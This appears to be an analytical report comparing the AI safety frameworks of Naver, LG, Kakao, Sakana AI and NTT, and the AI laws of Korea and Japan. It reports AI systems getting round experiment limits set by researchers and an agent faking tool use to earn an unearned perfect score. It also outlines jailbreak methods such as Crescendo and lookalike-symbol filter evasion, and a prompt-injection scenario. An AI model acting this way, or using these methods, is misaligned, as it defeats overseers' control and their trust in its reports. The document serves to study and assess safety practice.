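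Naver has not made clear whether the evaluations from its 2024 framework continue. ASF 2.0 does not mention them, and Song's reported remarks are inconclusive. Lee calls ASF 2.0 an update of the old framework and describes a move away from a single performance-based standard, which suggests that Naver has dropped the sixfold trigger. But 정 describes ASF 2.0 as covering models' performance and risk level as well as user protection.

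Naver's website still has the 2024 framework, without any notice of withdrawal. Its cover names the AI Safety Center, which dates from March 2026, as the body in charge, so someone updated the cover nearly two years after the framework first appeared. The 2024 rules may therefore still apply alongside the new ones. Alternatively, Naver may have changed the cover in the spring, before ASF 2.0 was ready, and then forgotten about it.

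### Outside grades

SaferAI ranked Naver second to last on criteria that favor specific tests and thresholds. The 2024 framework has almost none apart from the sixfold trigger. The framework scored highest on governance, where Naver had at least described a route from its staff to the board.

ASF 2.0 might score higher on governance because of the separate AI Safety Center, but it would probably lose marks for dropping the trigger and the "do not deploy" rule. SaferAI's criteria concern severe risks, so they would give Naver little credit for safer health advice or shopping agents. A low grade is therefore good evidence about Naver's preparation for a catastrophe, but weak evidence about the safety of its search engine.

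Outside graders also gave the leading developers low marks for safety. *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점* (이, 2026) reports that Anthropic got the best grade of the nine companies compared, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Direct tests of Naver's models would be more informative than grades for its documents. According to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, Korea's AI Safety Institute kept its model evaluation results private from its launch in November 2024, but decided in June 2026 to publish them gradually. Results for a Naver model would give outsiders evidence not selected by the company.

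### Whether the revision is a retreat

Naver's 2024 framework included a written plan to look for signs of loss of control, and the 2026 revision has none. The three reasons for the revision don't support dropping it. Building AI into more services gives it more ways to do harm without changing the dangers of the model itself. Combining models from several companies makes a system harder to understand, and so probably harder to control. The AI Basic Act relies on training compute, so it is an odd reason to drop a rule based on compute.

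In Naver's defence, the parts it dropped may never have protected anyone, because an evaluation with no defined tests and no consequences is a weak safeguard, and Naver had no model near the frontier. But its services reach tens of millions of people, who can already lose money or get bad medical advice. When Naver uses another company's model, it may not know how much compute was used to train it and usually cannot retrain it, but it can still test the finished service and decide what the model is allowed to do there.

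ASF 2.0 may deal with small losses of control better than the 2024 framework did. The 2024 definition of loss of control requires the disempowerment of the human species, so it does not apply to a shopping agent that ignores its spending limit. Under ASF 2.0, the overspending is clearly economic harm to a user. Naver acknowledges that agents increasingly reason and act on their own, within limits that users set, and promises to examine whether this creates risks that it needs to define. A new category for agents that exceed those limits would be a natural way to bring loss of control back into the framework.

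But Naver develops military AI as well as services. OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* (2026) describes a small model that Naver's cloud business designed for drones and tactical vehicles. On 7 July, the date on ASF 2.0, ZDNet Korea reported that Naver and the aircraft maker KAI would build AI "brains" for fighter jets and drones. The AI Basic Act exempts some AI that serves only defence or national security, so such systems might fall outside ASF 2.0's special domain.

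Naver is also putting 4,000 of its own processors, worth about 200 billion won, into a project to build AI for cybersecurity. 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것* says the reason is that Korea needs a model it can use in a national emergency without relying on foreign ones. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also help attackers find them. Under ASF Beta, Naver could have treated the model as a special-purpose system and limited it to authorised users, or not released it at all. ASF 2.0 has no equivalent rule, although Naver could still choose to restrict access.

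Naver has strong reasons to manage its services, but it could have done that and kept the older rules too. A quarterly check on a model well behind the frontier would take little effort, and a "do not deploy" rule wouldn't restrict a company until it had something dangerous to deploy. The revision probably makes Naver's present products safer, but it leaves the company with fewer written limits on the more capable models it may build later. Those limits could be needed first for the cybersecurity model.

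## LG's and Kakao's ethics reports and safety policies

LG AI Research and Kakao signed only the looser of the two pledges made in Seoul, so neither promised a framework for severe risk. Both publish yearly ethics reports instead. LG's list of risks includes biological weapons and AI that extends its own abilities without permission. Kakao has a clear chain of approval for each release. But neither LG's 2025 report nor Kakao's 2024 report specifies a test result that would make the company stop developing a model.

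### Ethics reports and frontier safety frameworks

Ethics reports mainly cover problems such as bias, privacy, copyright and harmful answers. These problems are common, they mostly hurt people one at a time, and the company can often fix them. If a chatbot gives women worse advice about loans, its developers can measure the gap, retrain the model and publish the improvement a year later.

A frontier safety framework sets conditions for stopping, often for a model that does not exist yet. If a model can guide a novice through growing a deadly virus, an improvement next year could come too late to prevent deaths. The company also needs to set the limit before it sees the test result, because managers who have spent heavily on a model will be tempted to decide that the result is acceptable.

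### LG's list of 226 risks

LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) includes a full list of the risks that the laboratory checks for, called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy and divided into four domains. LG created it because it thought international standards might miss the law, history and culture of countries outside the West.

| Domain | Categories | Examples |
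|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Encouraging suicide, covert recording, developing biological weapons |
| Social safety | 75 | Fraud, copyright infringement, making nuclear weapons, attacks on power grids |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Denying colonial-era crimes, hostility between regions, exploiting exam stress |
| Future risk | 36 | Evading human oversight, self-replication, false claims of consciousness |

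One category, on biased political expression, appears twice with the same description, so there are really 225.

LG covers weapons well, with one category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, another for biological weapons, and others for explosives and for the misuse of AI in bioengineering.

LG classes loss of control as a future risk. It lists AI agents that secretly coordinate with one another, agents that exceed their authority, and systems that expand their abilities or keep themselves running without human permission. The category for evading oversight is more ambiguous, because LG describes it as AI "being used to" get round human monitoring. That wording suggests a person gives the order, which would make it misuse.

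LG also has a category for AGI, which covers AI systems that promote or speed up AGI development "without adequate safety measures, alignment research, or consideration of existential risks". A model might fail on this point if it told a worried user "don't worry", as Son told President Lee.

These categories make LG's list broader than Naver's 2026 framework, which has no category for loss of control and does not mention weapons. The list commits LG to looking for these risks but not to any particular response. LG also doesn't rank the risks by severity. Six of the 36 future risks concern monopoly, digital dependence and similar threats to national independence, the worries behind sovereign AI, and LG gives them the same standing as self-replication.

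### How LG tests its models

LG's own benchmark, KGC-SAFETY, has 2,260 test items, ten for each category. They range from simple questions to long conversations and attempts to trick the model, in Korean, English and other languages. Each category has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as inappropriate. LG AI Research compared the first K-EXAONE, released in January 2026, with three other open-weight models. The scores are the percentage of acceptable answers.

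| Model | Developer | All categories | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | 66.2 | 54.7 |

K-EXAONE therefore gave about 88 inappropriate answers, 18 of them on future risks. Which items it failed matters a great deal, because the benchmark gives items on exam stress as much weight as items on nuclear weapons. A model that failed all ten items on biological weapons and passed everything else would score 99.6.

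Ten items are also too few for the most serious categories. If a model passes all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A failure rate that high may be tolerable for a category such as gaming addiction, but not for nerve gas.

LG calls the benchmark an independent validation, but LG wrote both the list of risks and the test. It also trained EXAONE on weaknesses that its testers had found while working through the same list, and rival models had no such preparation. *AssurAI* (2025), a separate Korean set of safety tests, reports a less flattering result for an older model, EXAONE 3.5, which averaged 3.90 out of 5 across 35 kinds of risk, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model did especially well on hate speech, harm to children and privacy. The two scores can't be converted into each other, so *AssurAI* neither confirms nor refutes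 LG's 96.1.

The testing that produced the training data is more impressive than the score. LG had its own staff and outside specialists attack EXAONE in six languages. In one method, called Crescendo, the attacker begins with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful one in small steps, so no single message looks alarming. In other methods, the attacker hides the request in a harmless setting or replaces letters with lookalike symbols to get past a filter. The attackers found kinds of risk missing from the list. LG added them and trained the model to refuse such requests or answer them safely.

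These tests measure how a model answers rather than what it can do. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses gets the same mark as one that lacks the knowledge. For a chatbot on LG's own servers, the refusal may be enough. But LG publishes the weights of its EXAONE models, and people had downloaded them more than 8.8 million times by December 2025. Anyone with the skill to retrain a downloaded model can weaken its refusals without removing the knowledge. Before releasing weights, LG would need to know what the model can do with its refusals removed.

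Questions and answers are an even weaker test of loss of control. A model can explain why AI should not copy itself, then copy itself when that would help it finish a task. A better test would place the model in a simulated network and check, for example, whether it copies itself to a second server when the first is about to shut down. LG's description of KGC-SAFETY includes conversations and attacks but no tests of this kind.

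The results also apply only to the first K-EXAONE. LG has since released versions 2.0 and 2.5, which are more capable, and a good score for an earlier model is not evidence about later ones.

### What can hold up a project at LG

LG requires every AI project to go through an ethical impact assessment. The team describes the project, identifies possible harms, chooses remedies, gives each a priority and a deadline, and checks whether it carried them out. LG has linked the assessment to its project management system, so a team that hasn't completed it cannot move to the next stage.

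In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks. Sixty percent concerned data. The most common problem was data that didn't represent the people or situations the system would deal with, followed by copyright and poor data preparation. Unclear responsibilities made up 14 percent, up from 8 percent the year before, as LG took on more projects with outside partners.

LG built an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, to trace where training data came from and identify copyright risks. LG used it on 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use and found that only 605 were safe to use.

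The assessment leads teams to fix problems, but it doesn't work as a stopping rule, because teams have to complete it but don't have to pass it. By the end of their projects, teams had carried out 82 percent of the planned remedies. LG AI Research attributes most of the rest to postponed projects and work carried over to a later phase. Delay is reasonable for a gap in the data, which a team can fill in the next version. It would be alarming for a model that had just helped a tester design a pathogen, and LG has published no separate rule for such a case.

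The laboratory's AI Ethics Committee, made up entirely of its own executives, makes the final decision on ethical issues. The committee could presumably block a model, but LG has not specified what would require it to do so.

### What LG's leaders emphasise

Honglak Lee and Im Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-heads, signed the report's opening message on 19 February 2026. They call their commitment to safety and trust "unconditional" and expect a worldwide system for governing AI to emerge eventually. They write at most length about an economic danger, which is that AI tends to reward a few early winners and leave everyone else dependent on them. They aim to address this by building EXAONE and sharing it.

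Their speeches in the report have the same theme. Lee told the APEC CEO Summit in 2025 that open-weight models would let anyone develop and use AI safely. Im told a forum in Korea that everyone should be able to take part in AI's growth. LG (2026) announced in March that the group's leadership saw "speed" as the main driver of the move to AI. None of these statements shows what the executives think about superintelligence, but company reports and business summits give them little reason to discuss it. LG's list of risks does show that somebody at the laboratory has thought about AGI and human survival.

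Lee's point about open weights conflicts with part of that list. Sharing a model reduces the power of a few large companies, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. LG treats both monopoly and biological weapons as risks without explaining how it would choose between them.

### Kakao's risk policy

Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative, or "Kakao ASI", on 23 October 2024 at its annual developer conference. "ASI" here does not refer to artificial superintelligence. The policy applies from a system's design to its updates after launch, and it covers deliberate harm as well as harm from negligence and mistakes, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024).

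Kakao staff identify risks, assess them and respond, then repeat the cycle. The company's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* classifies risks by source, as technical if they come from the AI and ethical if they come from a human. For example, an invented court ruling in a chatbot's answer would be a technical risk, and a user's request for a fake nude photograph would be an ethical one.

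This division resembles the one between loss of control and misuse. An agent that disabled its own monitoring would be a technical risk, and a terrorist's request for a poison would be an ethical one. But Kakao names neither danger in its account of the policy, and it sorts risks by cause, not by size, so the invented court ruling and the agent that disabled its monitoring would be in the same class. Some cases also have two causes. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and Kakao's agent follows them and empties a customer's account, the stranger's attack and the agent's failure both contribute to the loss.

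The policy is based on ten principles, including fairness, privacy and the protection of users. Kakao added the tenth, on user autonomy, in autumn 2024. In it, Kakao promises to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their independence or endanger their safety. Kakao's technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), explains that faulty AI and excessive dependence on it had already combined to threaten people's lives. Kakao's concern here was for individual users, not about humanity losing control of AI.

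### Who can stop a release at Kakao

The AI Safety team first assesses the model or service. A company-wide risk management committee, which meets monthly, reviews the result and decides which matters to refer to senior management. Senior management then makes the final decision on whether to approve the release.

Kakao also has a shorter checklist for all AI services in the group, and ten affiliates were taking part by 2024. Kakao cut it from 63 questions to seven essential points so that every affiliate could use it. Before an affiliate launches or updates a service, a technical leader completes the checklist, lawyers review it and the affiliate's chief executive signs it. A group committee keeps the result. Kakao admits that a completed checklist cannot guarantee that the service is safe.

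The chief executive can stop a release by not signing, and senior management can stop one by withholding approval. This is better than leaving the decision to the engineers, since a named person has to accept responsibility. But if the AI Safety team reported that a new model gives usable advice on making a toxin, the published procedure would let management cancel the model, delay it, or release it with a filter. In 2024 the team was also part of Kanana X, the division that runs Kakao's AI services, so the people reporting risks worked for the division launching the products.

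KakaoBank, the group's online bank, has a firmer rule. It rates each AI model as low, medium or high risk. The bank's safety checks are voluntary for low-risk models and mandatory for medium- and high-risk ones, and high-risk models also need approval from its chief AI governance officer. A frontier framework similarly requires a stricter response automatically when a test result is worse, but KakaoBank's scale has no top level at which the bank must always reject a model.

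### Kakao's safety filters

In May 2025 Kakao released three models that check the text going into and out of a chatbot. Kanana Safeguard looks for harmful content such as hate speech, harassment and sexual material. Kanana Safeguard-Siren flags requests that could cause legal trouble, for example over personal data or copyright. Kanana Safeguard-Prompt detects attempts to manipulate the AI. Kakao (2025) offers all three free for commercial use and reports that they outperform leading foreign filters on Korean text. In June 2026 Kakao (2026) agreed to make them available on telecoms group KT's cloud platform, which could protect the users of many smaller companies.

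Kakao based its comparison on the F1 score. This combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 harmful messages arrive among many harmless ones. One filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 30 harmless messages, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall 0.90. Another catches 75 and wrongly flags eight, for a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. Both have an F1 of 0.82, so that score would not help Kakao choose between them, but the first misses ten harmful messages and the second misses 25. Kakao might sensibly prefer the second filter for insults, because it annoys fewer innocent users, but it should choose the first for requests about weapons.

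A text filter does little to prevent loss of control, because an agent can do harm by running a command that contains no offensive words. It also protects only the services that use it.

Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads Kakao's AI safety work, promised on the company's behalf at the release to build "technologies that incorporate social values". Under the policy, Shina Chung, the chief executive, must sign off on Kakao's own services. Her signature on a checklist about bias and transparency doesn't show what she thinks about extreme risk.

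Kakao's next ethics report, published on 31 December 2025, introduced a checklist for protecting young people, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025).

### Both companies against the standard of a frontier framework

| Element of a frontier framework | LG AI Research | Kakao |
|---|---|---|
| Names severe dangers | Yes: weapons, self-replication, AGI without safety work | Not by name; sorts risks by human or AI cause |
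| Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests answers, with ten items per category | Assesses models before release; filters check text |
| Sets a limit in advance | For single answers, not for models | No |
| Says when to stop | No | No |
| Gives someone the power to stop | Ethics committee of executives | Senior management; chief executive for each service |
| Publishes results | Scores for four broad domains | Claims about its filters, not results for each model |

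LG is closer to a framework in its knowledge of the dangers and Kakao in its procedure for approving releases.

### Whether these are the right risks to manage

Both companies have a good case for concentrating on everyday harm, because it is already happening and their work reduces it. In 2020 Kakao introduced a program that hides abusive comments on its news service. By 2023 the number of comments removed after user complaints had fallen by 94.7 percent. Some of the fall may reflect fewer comments overall, which Kakao does not adjust for, but most of the fall came in the first year. A Korean pensioner is also much more likely to lose money to a fraudulent text message than to die from an AI-designed virus. KakaoBank has a tool that examines suspicious messages, such as one from a "son" with a broken phone who needs a quick reply, and explains why they look like fraud.

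The companies can also argue that their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. A terrorist would have little reason to choose K-EXAONE, which is well behind the leading American models. If a more capable open-weight model is already available and refuses less often, as LG's own figures for DeepSeek suggest, LG's release adds very little danger.

This argument is strong today, but it will no longer hold if LG reaches the frontier, as Im hopes it will by January 2027. It also depends on danger rising with general ability, and LG sells expertise in particular fields. Kim Youchul, its head of strategy, told a United Nations summit in 2025 that EXAONE had cut the search for a patient's treatment from two weeks to one minute and the development of a cosmetic ingredient to one day. The same skill could help someone find a poison, and a low average score would not rule that out.

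The Korean government's specialists take severe AI risks seriously. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that get around human oversight, among the dangers under discussion worldwide. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in January 2025 that even AI companies "do not fully understand the hidden dangers within AI", according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. He planned to work with LG, Naver and Kakao to build a system for managing those dangers. If he is right, a lack of complaints doesn't show that a company's model is harmless.

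As with Son's comparison between AI and cars, the disagreement is largely about whether people can learn from their mistakes. Lee Sang-ho, who chairs Kakao's group committee on technology ethics, writes that nobody can foresee every problem, so the committee tries to prevent what it can and fix the rest quickly. That approach is sound for services like news or banking, and nearly all of Kakao's products are similar. It suits LG less well because LG cannot fix a model that others have already downloaded.

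LG therefore has more reason than Kakao to add a stopping rule, and it would have less work to do because it already has the categories, the testers and a committee. It could hire biologists and chemists to question each new model with its refusals removed, and promise not to publish the weights if these experts obtained working instructions.

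## Risk statements from Sakana AI and NTT

Researchers at Sakana AI have built one system that writes scientific papers and another that rewrites its own code, and they have reported unwanted behaviour in both. The company has since opened a laboratory for self-improving AI, but it does not appear to have published a safety framework. In April 2024, NTT and the Yomiuri newspaper group warned that convincing false content could destroy public trust and, at worst, democracy.

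### The AI Scientist

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that does machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A person supplies a small working program, such as one that trains a model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model proposes ideas, scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any that are too similar to published work.
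2. A coding assistant changes the program to test an idea. It gets up to four more attempts when the code fails, and can plan up to five rounds of experiments.
3. The assistant writes a paper from its notes and charts, and searches a database for related work to cite.
4. A separate AI reviewer grades the paper using a leading conference's guidelines.

The researchers tried four language models. The table shows the results for the best one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI reviewer assigned the grades, on a scale where 2 is a strong reject and 6 is a weak accept.

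| Topic | Ideas | Finished papers | Average grade | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (a method for generating images) | 51 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Language models | 52 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Grokking (sudden learning late in training) | 51 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |

These 83 papers cost about $750, or $9 each. Lu and colleagues advertise a cost of under $15 a paper, but their figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o work out at about $20.

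The grades are probably too high. On 500 real conference papers, the AI reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers overall, but it accepted 31 percent of the bad papers, compared with 17 percent for humans. The AI Scientist also sometimes invented results, and the researchers advise readers not to take its papers at face value. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside assessment, points out that the system's most positive reviewers had not tried it. Later versions did better, and a paper by the second version passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025. *Nature* published an article on the project in March 2026.

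In some runs, the system got round limits the researchers had set for its experiments. Lu and colleagues write that this has implications for AI safety, and recommend running the system in a strictly isolated environment, with limited storage and no internet access beyond the database of papers.

They also describe a much worse possibility. If such a system could run a robotic biology laboratory and were told to find interesting new materials, it might create dangerous viruses or poisons "before we can intervene", even if nobody intended it. Naver's 2024 framework treats biochemical weapons as a form of misuse by someone who wants the weapon, so it may not cover such an accident.

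### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

Their experiment starts with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes has excellent descendants.

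After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the researchers had the same unmodified agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the self-improvement helped.

The system gave its underlying language model better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts at a task and choosing the best, but never changed the model itself. These improvements also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5 percent with the improved one. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, since the system could not retrain its model or alter the procedure for choosing agents.

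Zhang and colleagues warn that tests may leave out qualities that matter, such as safety. A self-improving system could then "amplify misalignment over successive generations", and its code could become too complicated for people to understand. They ran every agent in isolation with strict time limits, and monitored and recorded every change. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment on false reports of tool use, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents because such cheating was more common when it was visible. They suggest giving future systems a part that the AI cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

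They are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but write that "scaled up versions of it could be".

### Sakana's laboratory for self-improving AI

In June 2026 Sakana AI opened its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which aims to have AI agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. The company expects this to start an "autonomous self-upgrade cycle". Schmidhuber joined as chief scientific adviser in September and is involved with the lab. The lab also wants frontier-scale systems that can eventually act in the physical world, according to a Sakana AI job advertisement.

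Sakana had already built several of the parts. Its ShinkaEvolve software improves programs by trial and error and needed only 150 attempts on one kind of problem. Its ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by retraining the model. The model designs teams of AI agents with different roles, judges their work and learns from the records. Two cycles raised its performance for a given amount of output by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, or roughly 10 to 26 percent a cycle if both contributed equally. Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

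Tang begins with the problem that a model's work may become too advanced for even human experts to assess reliably, leaving the model as the best available judge of its own output. Tang presents this as an obstacle to faster progress, but it is also a central reason to fear loss of control. Experts who can't assess the work may not notice that the model has learned to meet its own standards instead of doing what they wanted.

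Sakana acknowledges part of this danger. In its announcement of the lab, it lists changes that pass tests but fail in real use, and agents that "find shortcuts around the constraints they were given". It calls such failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. According to heise online's *AIs that program themselves*, the company promises to publish negative results and build verifiable safety mechanisms into its systems. Heise contrasts this with Anthropic, which had warned that people could lose control of AI that develops itself and called for a coordinated slowdown.

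Sakana's main argument for the lab is that self-improvement could work with modest computing power, so countries like Japan could compete with the United States and China. The Decoder calls this plausible but unproven. If Sakana is right, more countries and institutions will be able to build self-improving systems, which the company regards as a public good but which would also make supervision harder. A law like Korea's, which relies on training compute, could fail to cover a system that became dangerous through many improvements, each needing little compute.

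### What Sakana's founders have said

David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive, set out his case for Japanese AI at a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026. According to the company, he wants Japan to be able to train models from scratch, adapt them to Japanese values and combine them with the world's leading models. Sakana AI's Fugu system is designed for combining models. The company's *Sakana Fugu* presents the system as a way to get frontier performance without depending on a single vendor.

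Ha also argued that intelligence comes from constraints. About ten years ago, he asked an AI program to design a walking robot. When he limited the robot's size and energy use, the program produced a small one that walked like an insect. Without limits, it produced a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal. Ha used the story to argue for efficiency, but it is also a harmless example of the problem in his company's papers, because the program met the goal in a way nobody wanted. He did not make the second point in the talk, or discuss severe risk or regulation.

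The chief executive had spoken about a related problem in an early 2025 interview, where he discussed a mistake in a Sakana paper and AI's tendency to cheat. Sakana AI lists the interview among its announcements.

Llion Jones, Sakana AI's chief technology officer, helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most language models. He doubts that larger Transformers will be enough to reach AGI. Sakana AI (2026) reported his view in September, when it announced a group to look for alternatives, and noted that current systems still invent facts and do badly in unfamiliar situations. If Jones is right, AGI may take longer than Son predicts. But the announcement also mentions recursive self-improvement as one way to find the missing breakthrough, so his doubts are not a reason to think the danger is distant.

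Ren Ito, the chairman, is a former diplomat. In mid-2026 he became a founding member of a global committee for AI for Good, a United Nations programme. The appointment does not show what he thinks about loss of control.

### The proposal by NTT and Yomiuri

On 8 April 2024 NTT and Yomiuri Shimbun Holdings published a joint proposal on generative AI, with researchers at Keio University as its secretariat. NTT (2024) identifies Akira Shimada as the company's president at the time. Fortune (2024) reported a warning that unchecked AI could lead to the collapse of society. NTT's *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024) is more conditional. The companies write that, at worst, "democracy and social order could collapse" and wars could follow.

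They start from the premise that AI "lies with confidence" and people are easily fooled. Online platforms compete for attention, and generative AI makes it cheap to produce material that attracts attention, whether or not the material is true. Newspapers and researchers may then lose the income that rewards them for checking facts. As reliable information becomes scarcer, people distrust one another and democratic debate breaks down.

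The companies do not explain how this would lead to war. A government might mistake a fake video of an attack for a real one, or voters who have seen it might demand revenge. But governments have other sources of information, and propaganda caused wars long before AI. The argument that AI could seriously damage public debate is stronger than the argument that it could lead to war.

The proposal also states that humans "cannot fully control this technology". Its explanation concerns inaccurate answers, bias, copyright and the difficulty of checking what AI produces, rather than a system that resists correction.

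They asked for:

- enforceable laws that strictly limit generative AI in elections and security
- mostly voluntary or jointly agreed rules elsewhere, with further legislation possible later
- caution in schools, especially for children who cannot yet judge AI's answers well
- copyright protection that works in practice without restricting AI too much
- technology such as Originator Profile, which lets readers verify who published something online
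- several AI systems of equal standing, so that users need not depend on one

Some of these requests suited the companies. A newspaper group benefits from stronger copyright, and NTT had started selling its own language model, tsuzumi, the month before. The companies also suggested that businesses dealing directly with users should reduce and absorb the risks, which would put much of the burden on NTT's customers when they build services on its model. Still, asking for enforceable limits in two areas went further than the voluntary promises other companies made in Seoul the following month, and Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

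NTT and Yomiuri promised to continue making recommendations. NTT's November 2026 announcement about AI that finds software flaws addresses a different threat, cyberattacks. It concerns a product, so it does not show whether NTT's leaders still fear the worst case they described in 2024.

### Unexpected behaviour and harmful content

Sakana's researchers worry about AI that does something its developers did not want, whereas NTT and Yomiuri worry about how AI-made content affects people, even when the AI works as intended. For example, a chatbot could damage an election by obeying a campaign worker who asks for 10,000 differently worded posts falsely claiming that a polling station has closed. Running the chatbot in isolation would not help, because the worker would copy the posts out. Conversely, proof of who published an article would not stop an agent from switching off its own monitoring,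 because the agent can do that without deceiving the public.

The evidence for the two dangers also differs. Sakana's researchers observed unwanted behaviour directly, but only in small experiments where it did little harm. NTT and Yomiuri wrote about a society where false content already spreads, but they had no experiment showing that it could bring down a democracy.

The two worries partly overlap. Lu and colleagues fear that large numbers of AI-written papers could overwhelm peer reviewers, and they want such papers clearly labeled, which resembles the NTT proposal applied to science. Sakana has also built a system for a Japanese government project against false information, and Yomiuri itself reported on the company's work in March 2026. A society that cannot agree on facts would also find it harder to respond to an AI system that had escaped control, because many people would not believe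 the warnings.

Sakana also does defence work, including a contract with Japan's defence ministry to test AI for analysis. Security is one of the two areas in which NTT and Yomiuri wanted strict laws.

### Whether a safety section reveals company policy

A safety section is primarily evidence of what the researchers think. Conferences often expect one, and Zhang and colleagues include an ethics statement that follows the code of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They also state that their employers did not influence the experiments, the analysis or the decision to publish. Four of the five authors list the University of British Columbia as an affiliation and three list Sakana, but none is a Sakana founder. The AI Scientist paper, which contains the warning about accidental viruses, is better evidence about the company because Ha, Sakana's chief executive, is an author.

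Warnings from Sakana's researchers affected how its staff ran experiments and how the company described its own work. The AI Scientist had little isolation, and its developers recommended more. Nine months later, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which involved three of the same researchers, ran in isolation. When the company opened its lab in 2026, it listed some of the same failures.

There is much less sign that these statements limited what Sakana builds. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that a larger version of their system could be unsafe, and a year later Sakana created a lab to pursue more powerful self-improvement. The two can be consistent, because a company can scale up a system and its safeguards together, but Sakana has not said publicly what test result would make it stop.

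Sakana AI's list of announcements up to 20 November 2026 contains no safety framework, and the company did not sign the Seoul commitments. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 June, sets rules for customers, which can discourage misuse but do not govern the company's own experiments. A framework would already be useful for Fugu-Cyber, Sakana's cybersecurity model. The developers of the models that Fugu directs have their own safeguards, but the models may be able to do things together that none could do alone.

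In November 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group, separate from its commercial business, to study cyber defence and the safety of AI itself. One of its questions is how to check an automated repair against criteria that the AI "itself cannot rewrite". This addresses the problem of the agent that received a perfect score it had not earned. Sakana AI's *Member of Technical Staff (Security Research Group)*, a job advertisement, also asks researchers to assess how others might misuse new techniques. The group's mission is to publish research, benchmarks and guidelines, which does not in itself give it the power to block a Sakana release.

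The small language model that Sakana plans to release in spring 2027 may not need elaborate rules on biological weapons, but the lab could already adopt a stopping rule for its experiments. For example, it could promise to halt any self-improvement run in which an agent evades monitoring, and to resume only after people outside the lab have reviewed the cause.

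## The AI laws of Korea and Japan and what companies said about them

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to look for severe risks and report serious accidents within 24 hours. No Korean company appears to be covered by these duties. LG's first K-EXAONE model used about one sixty-sixth of the training compute at which they apply. Korean companies and their associations have mostly discussed the Act in terms of cost and competition. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and has no penalties.

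### How Korea got its law

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that officials at Korea's science ministry have hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they included rules to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argued for lighter, sector-by-sector rules while parliament was drafting the Act, so he isn't a neutral source on the ministry's motives.

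An earlier bill included the principle "allow first, regulate later". Activist groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle in 2023, and the bill lapsed in 2024. Lawmakers then merged 19 new bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. The chairman of parliament's legislation committee admitted that the text might be incomplete, but wanted it to go ahead and thought amendments could complete it later.

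Korea's law leans towards promoting AI. In the article list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), 17 articles deal with developing the technology and the industry. They cover training data, start-ups, research institutes, AI clusters, data centres and help with the cost of using AI services. Only six contain the main duties of AI businesses.

### Labels and high-impact AI

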